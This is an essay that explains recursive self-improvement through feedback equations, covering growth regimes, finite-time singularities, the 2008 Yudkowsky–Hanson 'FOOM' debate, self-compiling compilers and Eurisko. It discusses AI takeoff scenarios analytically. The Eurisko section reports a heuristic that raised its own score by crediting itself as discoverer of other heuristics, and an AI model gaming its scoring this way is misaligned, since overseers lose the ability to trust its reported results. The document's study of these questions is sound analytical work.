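# Recursive self-improvement as a feedback equation: when a loop makes growth accelerate and when it does not

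## Feedback equations and the kinds of growth they give

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which a system's improvements help produce its next improvements. The phrase comes from writing about artificial intelligence (AI), where it refers to AI systems that do some or all of the research behind better AI systems. The pattern is older and much more common. Interest on a bank balance earns further interest, and engineers design new computer chips on machines that run on earlier chips. In each case, the amount of something affects how fast it grows. Mathematicians write such a process as a feedback equation, dy/dt = F(y), where y is the amount (its level), dy/dt is how fast the level changes, and F is the rule that connects them.

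The shape of F determines whether such a loop speeds up, runs at a steady pace, slows down or stops, and a little calculus is enough to tell these cases apart.

### The calendar and the level

Suppose a bank account holds $1,000 and pays no interest, and its owner deposits $100 a year. After t years the balance y is 1,000 + 100t, which depends only on time and so has the form y = F(t). Now suppose the owner deposits nothing and the bank adds interest continuously at 10% a year. At first this balance also rises at $100 a year, but by the time it reaches $2,000 it rises at $200 a year, because the speed depends on the balance itself: dy/dt = 0.1·y.

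A record of past balances may not reveal which kind of account produced it. The interest-bearing balance follows the curve 1,000·e^(0.1t), and a patient owner with no interest at all could reproduce that curve by paying in the right sum every day. The difference appears when someone disturbs the level. A gift of $500 to the account without interest is still $500 ten years later. In the interest-bearing account it has become $1,359. (A 2008 debate, the subject of the next section, turned on replacing t by y in just this way.)

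### One family of equations, five kinds of growth

The simplest family of feedback equations is dy/dt = k·y^p, where k sets the pace and the exponent p sets how strongly the level of y affects its own growth. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) starts from the same family, with r as the exponent, because economists commonly use these equations to model AI progress. Starting from y = 1, the solution is y = (1 + (1 − p)kt)^(1/(1 − p)), except at p = 1, where it is e^(kt). With t in years and k = 0.1, initial growth is 10% a year for every p.

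| Exponent p | Level at time t | Year 1 | Year 5 | Year 9 | Growth rate in year 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | √(1 + 0.2t) | 1.10 | 1.41 | 1.67 | 3.6% |
| 0 | 1 + 0.1t | 1.10 | 1.50 | 1.90 | 5.3% |
| 1/2 | (1 + 0.05t)² | 1.10 | 1.56 | 2.10 | 6.9% |
| 1 | e^(0.1t) | 1.11 | 1.65 | 2.46 | 10% |
| 2 | 1/(1 − 0.1t) | 1.11 | 2.00 | 10.00 | 100% |

At p = −1 each gain makes the next one slower. At p = 0 the level of y does not affect the speed of growth, as in the account without interest. At p = 1/2 the loop helps, but with sublinear returns, so doubling y less than doubles the speed. Proportional feedback, p = 1, gives exponential growth. Any p above 1 gives hyperbolic growth, which reaches infinity in year 10 when p = 2.

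The columns in the table differ little at first. After one year the slowest and fastest processes are less than 2% apart. After five years the hyperbola is about a fifth above the exponential, and after nine years it is four times as high. Anyone with a short run of noisy data would struggle to tell the curves apart, and the exponent that decides the outcome is the hardest thing to estimate from such data. Ord makes the same complaint about AI, that the possible behaviours are very sensitive to small differences near the borderlines and that the available measures of machine intelligence are rough.

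### Two senses of acceleration

People say that a process "accelerates" when its speed, dy/dt, rises, as when a car goes from 50 to 60 kilometres an hour. They also say it when the growth rate rises. The growth rate is the speed divided by the level y, in percent per year.

Since dy/dt = F(y), the chain rule gives the rate of change of the speed as F′(y)·F(y), where F′ is the slope of F. The speed therefore increases whenever F is positive and rising. The p = 1/2 process meets this condition, and its speed climbs from 0.10 a year at the start to 0.145 in year 9. But its growth rate falls from 10% to 6.9% over the same period. For the growth rate to rise, F has to grow more than in proportion to y.

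Here, "accelerating growth" means a rising growth rate. This excludes exponential growth, though people often talk as if it counted. Ed Felten (2018), writing for CITP, Princeton's technology policy centre, gave the example of a savings account at 1% interest, which grows exponentially but never produces a "wealth explosion".

Economists use the elasticity of the speed with respect to the level, y·F′(y)/F(y), which is the percentage by which dy/dt rises when y rises by one percent. For a power law it equals p everywhere. For any other F it works as a local exponent, the value of p that fits best at the current level. If g is the growth rate and ε the elasticity, then dg/dt = g²·(ε − 1). This is why the curves in the table start out so close together. With g at 10% and ε at 2, the growth rate rises by only about one percentage point in the first year.

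Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) base their analysis of AI in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* on this threshold. As the technology improves, its growth rate falls if the elasticity is below 1, stays constant if it is exactly 1, and rises if it is above 1. They call acceleration self-sustaining when the growth rate rises with the level of technology while all outside inputs stay fixed. The condition on inputs matters because AI progress could also speed up when companies hire more people and buy more chips, just as a savings balance can grow at an increasing rate mainly because its owner deposits more each year.

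The pace k still matters. Ord points out that if AI made research ten times faster without changing the shape of the curve, each year would bring a decade of progress at the human-only rate. That might well be dangerous, but growth would accelerate only during the switch from the slow pace to the fast one.

### Fixed points and S-curves

A level at which F(y) = 0 is a fixed point, meaning that a process at that level stays there. If F is positive just below the fixed point and negative just above it, the process returns after a small disturbance, so the fixed point acts as a ceiling. If the signs are reversed, even a tiny disturbance makes the process move further away. An empty interest-bearing account is at a fixed point of the second kind, because it earns nothing while empty but starts to grow once it holds a single dollar.

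The standard equation with a ceiling is the logistic one, dy/dt = k·y·(1 − y/K), where K is the ceiling. When y is small, the term in brackets is close to 1 and growth is nearly exponential. As y nears K, that term shrinks to zero and the curve flattens into an S-shape. With a ceiling of 10, a starting level of 1 and the same initial growth of 10% a year, the level after five years is 1.62, against 1.65 for the pure exponential. After nine years it is 2.32, against 2.46. The gap is plain by year 30, when the logistic curve has reached 7.6 and the exponential 20. The speed of the logistic process rises until the level reaches half the ceiling, around year 20, although its growth rate falls from the start.

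Writers on AI progress know that an early S-curve can look exponential, but they disagree about where the present curves stand. In *Lossy self-improvement*, a 2026 essay on Interconnects, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert writes, "The bottom of every sigmoid feels like an exponential." (A sigmoid is an S-curve.) He expects progress to look closer to linear in hindsight. In *When AI builds itself* (2026), published by the AI company Anthropic, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark concede that the company's own exponential trends may turn out to be S-curves, but think this unlikely because they have not seen the curves bend. That is weaker evidence than it sounds, because in the example above the S-curve is still less than 2% below the exponential at year 5, when it has covered a sixth of its range.

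Growth can also accelerate at first and reach a ceiling later. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) models AI research as a process in which feedback makes researchers more productive, but progress gets harder as they approach a research frontier. Capability growth can amplify itself for a time. Close to the frontier, the added difficulty outweighs any bounded amount of feedback, and the amplification ends until a scientific advance moves the frontier outwards.

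### Growth that reaches infinity, on paper

The hyperbola in the table reaches infinity at year 10 because each doubling takes half as long as the one before. Growing from 1 to 2 takes five years, from 2 to 4 takes two and a half, and from 4 to 8 takes one and a quarter. There are infinitely many doublings, but their times add up to only ten years. Under exponential growth every doubling takes the same 6.9 years, so the quantity never reaches infinity in a finite time.

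The same reasoning gives a test for any F. At speed F(y), a small gain dy takes time dy/F(y), so the total time from the starting level to infinity is the integral of 1/F(y) over that range. If F stays positive and this integral is finite, y reaches infinity at a finite date, and growth is singular. For the power family with k = 0.1 and a start at 1, the integral is 10/(p − 1) years whenever p exceeds 1, which is ten years for an exponent of 2 and a hundred years for an exponent of 1.1.

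Within the power family, then, all accelerating growth reaches infinity at a finite date. Ord shows that growth outside the family can accelerate without doing so. For example, suppose dy/dt = 0.1·y·log(y), with the natural logarithm, and y starts at e, so that growth again begins at 10% a year. The growth rate now rises by a tenth of itself every year, reaching 27% after ten years and 74% after twenty. It keeps rising without limit, but y is finite at every date because the integral of 1/(y·log(y)) diverges. The elasticity here is 1 + 1/log(y), which falls towards 1 as y grows but always stays above it. *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, 2026) reports that Aghion, Jones and Jones call unbounded but always finite growth rates a "Type I" growth explosion, and infinite output at a finite date a "Type II" explosion.

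Since the test depends on F at arbitrarily high levels, a finite set of observations cannot settle it. Ord gives the example of a measure that grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the one after. Growth is accelerating, but if the pattern continues, the level never becomes infinite.

Few if any people who use singular models expect an actual infinity. The model must fail before reaching it, because something it left out takes over. For example, multiplying the right-hand side of the p = 2 equation by (1 − y/100) puts a ceiling on the level at 100. In year 9 the level is 8.2, where the original equation gives 10. The original goes to infinity at year 10, while the modified version passes 50 shortly afterwards and 99 before year 11. The hyperbola is badly wrong about the end but fairly accurate about most of the climb, including roughly when it happens. Ord defends singular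 models on the grounds that a hyperbola may fit over a very large range of capabilities even if it fits for only a short time.

The exception is when a quantity becomes infinite only because of the units used to measure it. Suppose we measure a machine's reliability by the average time between failures. If the machine becomes perfectly reliable on some date, that measure becomes infinite then, but this is possible because it only means that the share of correct answers has reached 100%.

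### Good's "unquestionably"

The classic argument for runaway machine intelligence comes from the statistician I. J. Good, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses the cleverest human in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so Good argued that such a machine could design better ones, and "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'".

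The premise that every machine can design a better one is not enough to establish the conclusion. It implies that F(y) is positive at every level the machines reach, which rules out a standstill at any of those levels. But it doesn't determine how much better each successor is, so it doesn't determine the exponent. *The Singularity* (Chalmers, 2010) calls the missing assumption the proportionality thesis: increases in intelligence always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. Chalmers notes that this might fail through diminishing returns, so that a 10% gain yields a 5% gain in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on. Compounding these gains gives a limit of about 21% above the starting point, even though every machine is better than its maker.

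Even the proportionality thesis does not make growth accelerate by itself. If each generation is 10% better than the last and takes equally long to build, growth is exponential, as in Felten's savings account example. For the growth rate to rise, the percentage gains have to get larger or the generations shorter. Chalmers calls the argument from shorter generations the "speed explosion" and regards it as logically independent of the argument from proportionality.

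Felten doubted the thesis because of evidence from chess. Over some thirty years, computing power and algorithms improved exponentially, while the ratings of chess programs rose almost linearly. If designing machines resembles chess, and the speed of improvement grows as the logarithm of intelligence, then growth is barely faster than linear. The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of David Thorstad's *Against the singularity hypothesis* reports that Thompson and colleagues found a similar pattern in chess, Go, protein folding and weather prediction, where hardware improved exponentially but performance improved linearly.

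But a chess rating, as Ord explains, is the logarithm of a more basic measure of strength, and the ratio of two players' strengths on that measure gives the odds that one beats the other. On that measure, the same programs improved exponentially. Chalmers had already conceded that an argument for an explosion that succeeds on one measure of intelligence will almost certainly fail on some rescaled one. Taking logarithms can turn accelerating growth into steady growth, but it can't remove a singularity, because if a quantity goes to infinity in finite time, its logarithm does too.

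The chess record is weaker evidence than it seems, for either side. The loop depends on how much faster a better machine produces the next improvement, and neither chess ratings nor transistor counts measure that. Good wrote "unquestionably", but he was guessing at an elasticity that nobody in 1965 had tried to measure. Chalmers took diminishing returns less seriously as an obstacle than the possibility that people, or the machines themselves, would choose not to continue the process or would prevent it from continuing.

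### Three meanings of recursive self-improvement

The term still has no settled meaning. In a 2026 note, two researchers at METR, an organisation that evaluates advanced AI systems, write that everyone agrees it involves feedback from what models can do to how models improve. By their account, some people apply it to any such feedback, some only to feedback strong enough for faster-than-exponential growth, and some only to improvement without humans.

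The loosest usage of "recursive self-improvement" is widespread. Ord includes cases where humans still do almost all the work and cases where the gains soon fizzle out. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) defines the process as AI facilitating its own research and development, and adds that the "self" is purely structural. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, describes it as "when AI systems help train their successors". In the equation, these definitions require only that F depend on y. Cunningham and colleagues object that almost any technology in human history would qualify under such a reading.

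Lambert, in an essay in Interconnects, requires much more. The loop must be closed, each model must bring bigger improvements than the last, and friction must not weaken the process over time. Burtsev's condition for what he calls self-amplifying improvement is similar but more exact. The ratio of the strength of the feedback to the rate at which research gets harder must be above 1. His capability scale is logarithmic, so a rising speed on it is a rising growth rate of efficiency, and the condition amounts, delays aside, to an elasticity above 1. In his basic model, more money or more researchers make progress faster without changing the ratio, so a steep curve on a chart does not prove that improvement is self-amplifying.

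Favaro and Clark at Anthropic use "recursive self-improvement" to mean an AI system that designs and develops its own successor fully autonomously, and they write, "We are not there yet". According to Cunningham's survey, Clark has elsewhere distinguished this "maximalist" version from a "prosaic" one, a compounding speedup in the productivity of AI companies. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes a similar distinction, adding the word "autonomous" for the stronger case. News reports use both meanings. In September 2026, Fortune described OpenAI's aim as models that build the next generation with little human intervention, while Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* described it as AI that helps to develop AI. A company could therefore truthfully claim to have achieved recursive self-improvement in one sense while denying it in the other.

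Full automation and accelerating growth can each occur without the other. If machines did all the research but each doubling of their ability raised the speed of progress by only 41%, as at p = 1/2, the growth rate would keep falling. If people still chose every experiment but each doubling of the tools' ability more than doubled the speed of progress, the growth rate would rise. Cunningham and colleagues therefore define the automation of research and self-sustaining acceleration separately. The two METR researchers among the paper's co-authors report that the team stopped using "recursive self-improvement" as a technical term.

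## From y = F(t) to dy/dt = F(y): the 2008 exchange between Yudkowsky and Hanson

In late 2008 Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI and its dangers, and the economist Robin Hanson argued about the future of AI on Overcoming Bias, a blog they shared. According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Hanson expected gradual change, something like the Agricultural or Industrial Revolution. Yudkowsky thought that at some point a single AI system would race ahead of everything else within weeks or hours, which he called "FOOM". He based part of his case on a small piece of mathematics, and they never agreed on what it meant.

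The step from y = F(t) to dy/dt = F(y) first appears in *Recursive Self-Improvement* (Yudkowsky, 1 December 2008), which starts from a bond that pays $10 a year. Total receipts grow linearly, y = m·t, if the owner spends the interest, and exponentially, dy/dt = m·y, if the owner uses it to buy more bonds. Yudkowsky proposed making the same change to any curve y = F(t) that a process follows without feedback, rewriting it as dy/dt = F(y). He used these equations to explain why he didn't expect past trends to continue, since the future would contain a feedback loop that the past did not. He did not think that solving them would yield a description of a self-improving AI.

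### Which loops count

Four days later, *Sustained Strong Recursion* (Yudkowsky, 2008) described a friend who earns $100,000 a year and spends it all. The friend is then persuaded to buy one ten-year bond for $10,000, and spends its $500 coupon every year. Past earnings have raised present earnings, but only once, and the friend's total earnings grow by $100,500 a year instead of $100,000. Yudkowsky would not call this a feedback loop, and he would not accept a plan to buy a $100 bond every year as one either. He tested each case by asking whether a windfall would change long-term earnings, as with the $500 gift to the two bank accounts earlier. An unexpected $10,000 makes no long-term difference under the $100 plan, but it does for someone who invests half of any found money.

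The friend then offers to invest 0.1% of all income, including the bond coupons. This does count as a sustained loop, though an extremely weak one. If the bonds pay 5%, income grows by 0.005% a year and takes nearly 14,000 years to double. Its equation has the same exponent, p = 1, as the equation for any fast-growing fortune.

In the comments, Hanson objected that "recursive" could mean two things. If it means accelerating growth, it is an open question whether a given scenario is recursive. If it means a loop of growth factors that each encourage the next, it is an open question whether the loop accelerates growth, and Hanson had already pointed out that some such loops do not.

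He gave no equations, but suppose that better tools (x) speed up science (y) and better science speeds up toolmaking, both with sublinear returns: dx/dt = √y and dy/dt = √x. If the two start out equal and small, each follows roughly t²/4. Each continually speeds up the other, but the proportional growth rate of both falls. In a loop of this kind, that rate rises only when the product of the two exponents is above 1, and here it is 1/4.

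Yudkowsky replied that by "adding a recursion" he meant replacing y = F(t) with dy/dt = F(y), in cases where that seems the natural thing to try. He did not mean accelerating growth or a loop of growth factors. Recursion in his sense was therefore a difference between two versions of a system, not a property that a given system has or lacks.

Hanson asked whether this amounted to "adding one more power to the derivative in the growth equation". Yudkowsky wasn't sure what the phrase meant and suspected that Hanson was picturing the effect wrongly. The phrase describes the substitution well. Any steadily rising curve satisfies some feedback equation, even if feedback had no part in producing it. The curve y = t², for instance, has speed 2t, which equals 2√y, so the exponent on y is already 1/2 before the substitution. The substitution replaces 2√y with y², which has exponent 2. For y = tⁿ the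 exponent goes from (n − 1)/n to n, a rise of n + 1/n − 1. This is exactly one for the bond, where n = 1, and more than one for every other positive n. The substitution therefore changes a process drastically, and whether closing a real loop changes it that much is an empirical question.

Hanson also objected to Yudkowsky's description of the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart, who hoped to make his team more productive with better computer tools, as "not recursive enough". Hanson thought recursion was either present or absent, so there couldn't be too little of it. Yudkowsky explained that Engelbart's tools did not speed up his engineering enough to yield further tools that would speed it up again. To judge a real case, Yudkowsky suggested asking whether much better or worse computers would change a chipmaker's progress tremendously or only by a small fraction. Hanson answered that he didn't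 know where "tremendous" began. The elasticity of the speed with respect to the level gives a dividing line, since growth accelerates when the elasticity is above 1 and not when it is below 1, but neither of them used the concept.

### What the substitution does

Yudkowsky gave four cases: t, e^t, t² and log t. The table adds √t and a function with a ceiling. C is a constant that depends on the starting level, and logarithms are natural.

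| Original curve, y = F(t) | Rewritten equation | Solution | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| e^t | dy/dt = e^y | −ln(C − t) | infinite at date C |
| t² | dy/dt = y² | 1/(C − t) | infinite at date C |
| t | dy/dt = y | e^t, times a constant | exponential |
| √t | dy/dt = √y | about t²/4 | growth rate falls, no ceiling |
| log t | dy/dt = log y | about t·log t | slightly faster than linear |
| 1 − e^(−t) | dy/dt = 1 − e^(−y) | about t, plus a constant | linear |

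The process in the √y row has to start above zero, and the one in the log y row has to start above 1, because log y is zero at 1 and negative below it.

In the last row, the original curve flattens out just below 1, yet the rewritten process climbs forever at about one unit a year. This is because F gives an amount in y = F(t) but an amount per year in dy/dt = F(y), so an upper bound on F now limits how fast y grows, not how large it gets. With any bounded F, growth is at most linear.

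Yudkowsky told Hanson that a function folded in on itself "can bottleneck for a billion years" if its output is flat or bounded. In the model behind his e^t example, researchers run as software on the chips they design, y is the working time they have experienced, and F(y) is the speed of their chips. When F is flat, the chips stop improving but the researchers' working time keeps growing linearly, which fits the table.

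### Slower than what?

After listing his examples, Yudkowsky added that with sublinear returns "the recursified version will be slower than the original". Whether this is right depends on what he meant by "the original".

If the original is read literally as y = F(t), the remark is false in the long run. When F never falls and is positive at the starting level, the rewritten process always grows at least as fast as it did at the start, so it stays on or above a rising straight line. Curves such as √t and log t eventually drop below any such line. In one of Yudkowsky's own examples, log t reaches 4.6 after a hundred years, while the rewritten process dy/dt = log y, starting from 2, reaches about 495.

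Perhaps he was comparing the speeds dy/dt = F(y) and dy/dt = F(t), where the second depends only on time. In that case he can be right for a long time. If F(x) = 0.1√x and both processes start just above zero, the time-driven process reaches 67 after 100 years and the feedback process only 25. Their speeds are equal in year 400, when the feedback process reaches a level of 400 and F therefore acts on the same number in both equations. The levels cross near year 711, and by year 1,000 the feedback process leads by 2,500 to 2,108. With F(x) = √x, which is ten times as strong, the speeds would cross in year 4. If F can never reach one unit a year, the speeds need not cross.

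In the chip model, suppose the researchers start running on their own chips once the chips match the speed of a human brain. As long as chips never get worse, the researchers experience at least as much time as passes on the calendar, so their chips are always at least as good as those human researchers would have had by the same date. The rewritten version is therefore at least as fast as the original, no matter how sublinear the returns are.

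The remark is plainly right in one comparison. Suppose the original process grew exponentially because outsiders kept adding inputs, such as a larger staff and budget every year. If those inputs are then frozen and the process depends on its own level, with sublinear returns, it grows more slowly. Starting from 1, dy/dt = 0.1√y reaches 4 after twenty years, while 10% growth compounded continuously reaches 7.4. This is probably the comparison that matters most for AI, where rising spending has fed the trend that people extrapolate. A loop with sublinear returns can be real and useful without making up for the lost growth in spending.

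*Sustained Strong Recursion* points out that the record of computer progress fits two hypotheses equally well, that chips improve exponentially with calendar time or with the time researchers spend thinking and experimenting. It argues for the second on causal grounds. A third possibility, which leaves a gap in the method, is that chips improve with the total effort put in, and that this effort has itself been growing. In that case e^t is the wrong F to substitute, and the finite-time infinity in the first row of the table does not follow.

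### "Flatline or blow up"

Yudkowsky made a stronger claim about real self-improving systems in *Recursive Self-Improvement*. When a complicated chain of equations feeds back on itself, he wrote, "it should either flatline or blow up". Anything in between, he argued, would need exactly the right law of diminishing returns to pass through an extremely narrow "keyhole". *Hard Takeoff* (Yudkowsky, 2008) repeats the claim that such a process should peter out rapidly or go FOOM. His example of petering out was self-optimizing compilers, which speed themselves up once and then stop.

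The power family behaves differently. For every exponent p between 0 and 1, the level rises without limit but never becomes infinite in finite time, and its percentage growth rate falls steadily. With p = 1/2 and growth starting at 10% a year, the first doubling takes 8.3 years, the second 11.7 and the third 16.6. Such growth neither flatlines nor explodes, and within this family it needs no fine tuning, because any exponent in that range produces it. Only exact exponential growth needs a precise value of p. Even with a negative p, the level keeps rising.

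Some equations do divide outcomes as Yudkowsky described. Suppose that improvement feeds on itself but something also wears it away, as in dy/dt = 0.1y² − 0.2y. The two terms balance at y = 2. A process that starts at 2.1 reaches infinity in a little over 15 years, while one that starts at 1.9 has halved by then and keeps shrinking towards zero. Yudkowsky seems to have had this kind of threshold in mind when he compared self-improvement to a nuclear chain reaction, which dies out if each neutron leads to 0.9994 more and grows if it leads to 1.0006. Hanson addressed the same issue in a later post, writing that the mathematics could suggest accelerating growth to infinity, but that for a real FOOM the loop had to be much stronger than the effects that mute it.

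Phil Goetz, a commenter, called the keyhole claim the most important and controversial in the argument. He thought it was convincing only if there was no negative feedback anywhere in the process, which seemed unlikely to him. Yudkowsky asked for a plausible example other than diminishing returns, which he thought the historical evidence nearly ruled out. But diminishing returns are enough to prevent a blow-up. In dy/dt = 0.1√y, there is no negative feedback and each gain makes the next gain of the same size come sooner, yet y never becomes infinite in finite time.

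Goetz raised a different objection under *Hard Takeoff*, where Yudkowsky had written that no mathematics could predict the trajectory of a takeoff quantitatively, because real life would be full of jumps and bottlenecks that feedback would amplify. Goetz suggested that Yudkowsky should then say he didn't know what would happen. He argued that someone who can't make quantitative predictions can't say that a takeoff might last an hour or a day but not six months.

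Yudkowsky answered that these were separate problems. He argued that we can calculate how small a keyhole would put the asteroid Apophis on course to hit Earth, even though its exact path may be hard to predict. He also restated "Flatline or FOOM" as meaning only that an AI's progress would not fall on the human timescale, and would be either slow enough to count as bottlenecked or fast enough to count as FOOM.

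This is a better argument, but it shifts from the shape of F to its pace. On this argument, a six-month takeoff is unlikely because few of the speeds at which a machine might improve are close to the human one. A later commenter objected that the constant m in dy/dt = m·y can take any value, and that no particular value separates fast from slow. At m = 0.1 a year, y doubles every seven years, and at m = 100 it doubles every two and a half days. Calling the values in between improbable requires a probability distribution over m.

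Figures that Yudkowsky gave later that month allow a rough estimate. At two gigahertz, a processor performs about 10^15 serial operations in a week and about 10^19 in a century, and he called this whole range a narrow window. If we assume that every power of ten from 10^9 operations (half a second) to 10^27 (roughly the age of the universe) is equally likely, the window covers four of the eighteen powers of ten, or 22%. That outcome is unlikely but far from negligible, and the assumption of an even spread favors Yudkowsky's argument.

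Goetz gave the reason in a follow-up. Humans would do all the early work of improving the AI, possibly for many years, and even afterwards it would depend for a time on the human economy, for example to build its parts. Its development would therefore begin at a human pace, and what happened next would depend on the exponent p. If progress runs at 10% a year when the AI takes over the work, then twenty years later it will be between 8.3% and 12.5% a year for any p between 0.9 and 1.1. If it starts at 100% a year, the same proportional changes take two years. Yudkowsky could reply that p is probably nowhere near 1, or that a single insight might make progress jump, but those would be claims about AI that the substitution does not support.

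### The form of F depends on the unit

Yudkowsky's evidence against diminishing returns came from evolution. He argued that natural selection is an optimizer of roughly constant power, and that it did not take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as from *Homo habilis* to *Homo erectus*. He concluded that the search for better brains had not run into diminishing returns, at least up to the human level. Hanson wrote that he had yet to comprehend this argument. One difficulty is that Yudkowsky treated the two transitions as steps of comparable size, which can't be established from the dates alone. If the second step was a hundred times larger than the first, returns were rising steeply, and if it was a hundredth of the size, they were collapsing.

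The form of a growth equation generally depends on the scale used to measure the quantity. Suppose y obeys dy/dt = F(y), and the same quantity is measured as z = h(y). By the chain rule, dz/dt = h′(y)·F(y), which, written as a function of z, usually differs from F. For example, if y grows exponentially, with dy/dt = k·y, then z = log y obeys dz/dt = k and grows linearly. The process is the same, but the exponent of the variable on the right-hand side has changed from 1 to 0.

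Chess ratings use the Elo scale, which is logarithmic, so a gap of 400 points corresponds to odds of ten to one. A program that gains 50 points every year improves linearly in Elo, while its odds against a fixed opponent improve by 33% a year. Ord notes that general measures of AI progress have the same weakness, since they could show increasing returns on one scale and diminishing returns on another, often with little agreement about which scale is more natural.

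Replacing y by y², or by any other positive power, doesn't change the kind of growth, because it never moves the exponent p across 1. Squaring y halves the distance between p and 1, so p = 1/2 becomes 3/4 and p = 2 becomes 3/2. Taking logarithms does change the kind of growth, so an argument about whether AI progress is accelerating may be an argument about whether to take logarithms.

Singular growth is more robust to a change of measure, because taking a logarithm does not remove the singularity. Ord calls two measures "similar" if each goes to infinity whenever the other does, and similar measures always agree on whether growth is singular. The chip model contains two similar measures. The researchers' experienced time is y = −ln(C − t), and the speed of their chips is s = e^y = 1/(C − t), the ordinary hyperbola, which obeys ds/dt = s². With C = 1, the chips are 1,000 times faster than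 at the start by t = 0.999 and a million times faster by t = 0.999999, while experienced time has risen only to 6.9 and then to 13.8. A plot of experienced time would show little sign of an explosion until the very end, but both quantities become infinite at t = 1.

The time between a machine's failures was an exception because, unlike the share of correct answers, it can grow to infinity. Ord warns that METR's time horizon, the length of task AI systems can complete, is a similar measure. It could become infinite if a system became perfectly reliable at the kinds of computer task in the benchmark. That system might still lack creativity or the ability to keep learning, and other systems might solve much harder problems with much less computing power.

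### The borderline case, y·log y

The substitution turns the straight line y = t into dy/dt = y, which gives exponential growth. The curve y = t^1.001 is hardly steeper, but it becomes dy/dt = y^1.001, whose solution reaches infinity at a finite date. In the long run, y = t·log t lies between these two curves. It becomes the previous section's equation, dy/dt = y·log y, whose solution grows faster than exponentially but stays finite at every date.

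This equation is easiest to understand on a logarithmic scale. If dy/dt = 0.1·y·log y, then z = log y obeys dz/dt = 0.1·z, which is ordinary exponential growth. The logarithm doubles every 6.9 years, so y is squared in that time. A chess program whose Elo rating grew by a fixed percentage each year would improve this way.

Because its growth rate rises without limit, y eventually outgrows every exponential. Starting from y = e, it takes a little over 36 years to overtake a quantity that starts at the same level and compounds continuously at 100% a year. But y never becomes infinite, because that would take infinitely many squarings and each one takes 6.9 years. Replacing log y with (log y)² is enough to make y reach infinity in ten years from the same starting point.

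Ord thinks the y·log y form could arise in practice if the two factors had different causes. If y is the number of AI researchers working on better AI, and each contributes in proportion to log y because colleagues' results help a little, then their total contribution is proportional to y·log y. He concedes that the zone is small. If ideas become harder to find, or researchers get in each other's way, the process could easily leave it.

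A finite-time infinity is also a poor guide to how fast a process grows before then. If dy/dt = 0.1·y^1.001 starts from the same level, e, it too grows at about 10% a year at first. After a century it has reached about 64,000, while the y·log y process has reached a number with more than 9,500 digits. Only the first process reaches infinity in finite time, and it takes about 9,990 years.

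## Compilers and coding agents that improve themselves

Yudkowsky's example of self-improvement that peters out was the optimizing compiler. A compiler translates the code people write into instructions a machine can run, and an optimizing compiler also rearranges those instructions so that the program runs faster. Since a compiler is itself a program, it can translate its own source code.

Suppose programmers write a new optimizing compiler and translate it with an old one that does no optimizing. The result, version 1, produces fast programs but runs slowly itself, and needs ten minutes to translate its own source code. This translation produces version 2, which does the same job in five minutes. When version 2 translates the source code again, the output is identical to version 2. Both versions apply the same rules for choosing instructions, so version 2 produces the same code in less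 time, not better code. The maintainers of GCC, a widely used compiler, use this fact to test it. Their standard procedure builds GCC three times in a row and compares the last two results, and a difference points to a bug.

Compiling itself makes the compiler faster, but it would need better optimization rules to improve any further. People kept inventing better rules, but slowly: in 1998 the computer scientist Todd Proebsting estimated that advances in compilers double the speed of programs only about every 18 years. A compiler that searched for good code under a time limit might gain slightly more from compiling itself a second time, because a faster version could try more possibilities before time ran out.

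Eurisko, which the computer scientist Douglas Lenat developed around 1980, could change its own rules. Lenat's earlier program AM had explored mathematics with heuristics, which are rules of thumb such as looking at the extreme cases of an interesting function. AM rediscovered the prime numbers from elementary ideas about sets but then produced little of interest, and Lenat concluded that it needed new heuristics for the concepts it had reached. In Eurisko he stored the heuristics in the same form as everything else it worked on, so that the program could alter, test and score them.

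Eurisko's fleet designs won a national tournament of a space-battle game in 1981, and won again in 1982 after the organisers changed the rules. Lenat gave himself about 60% of the credit for the first victory because he had regularly weeded the program's output by hand. Eurisko's self-modification still stalled, because its new heuristics did too little to help it find more. One new heuristic reached a high score by entering its own name as the discoverer of other valuable heuristics. In 1984 Lenat and John Seely Brown traced AM's early success to its programming language, Lisp, in which short pieces of code often correspond to meaningful mathematical ideas, so a small random change had a fair chance of producing another one. Heuristics required much longer pieces of code, and small changes to those rarely produced anything useful.

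### How a fading loop adds up

Suppose a first improvement is worth one unit, and every unit of gain leads to m further units in the next round. The second round then adds m, the third adds m², and for any m from 0 up to but not including 1 the total is

1 + m + m² + … = 1/(1 − m).

For the compiler, m is 0, so the total is 1, which is only the first gain. At m = 0.5, the rounds add 1, 0.5, 0.25 and so on, and the total is 2, double the first gain. Most of that increase comes within three or four rounds. At m = 0.9 the total is 10, and at m = 0.99 it is 100, so a loop that eventually stops can still multiply the first gain many times.

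This is a feedback equation in discrete steps. If y is the total so far, the next round adds 1 − (1 − m)·y. When m is below 1, this amount falls to zero at the fixed point y = 1/(1 − m). When m is exactly 1, every round adds the same amount, and when m is above 1, every round adds more than the last. With a constant m above 1, growth is exponential in the long run if a unit is a fixed quantity, but the growth rate itself rises from round to round if a unit is a doubling.

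Shrinking gains can still add up without limit. If successive rounds add 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the total eventually exceeds any given number. This is possible because the ratio of each gain to the previous one approaches 1. If that ratio stays below 1 by some fixed margin, the total is finite.

*The AI Explosion Might Never Happen* illustrates a weak loop with a company that spends $10 million a year making widgets and invests $5 million in research on a better process. The new process is 3% more efficient and saves $300,000 a year, so the research takes more than 16 years to pay for itself. m depends on how long the saving lasts. If the process becomes obsolete after ten years, it returns $3 million on the $5 million invested, so m is 0.6. If the company reinvests all the savings with the same success each time, the original $5 million funds a total of $12.5 million of research before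 the money runs out. If the process lasts twenty years, m is 1.2 and the loop keeps growing, though slowly enough that interest costs could easily cancel the profit.

### Ceilings and neglected parts

A loop may also start strong and weaken as it runs. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a "growth spurt" and describe two ways it can end.

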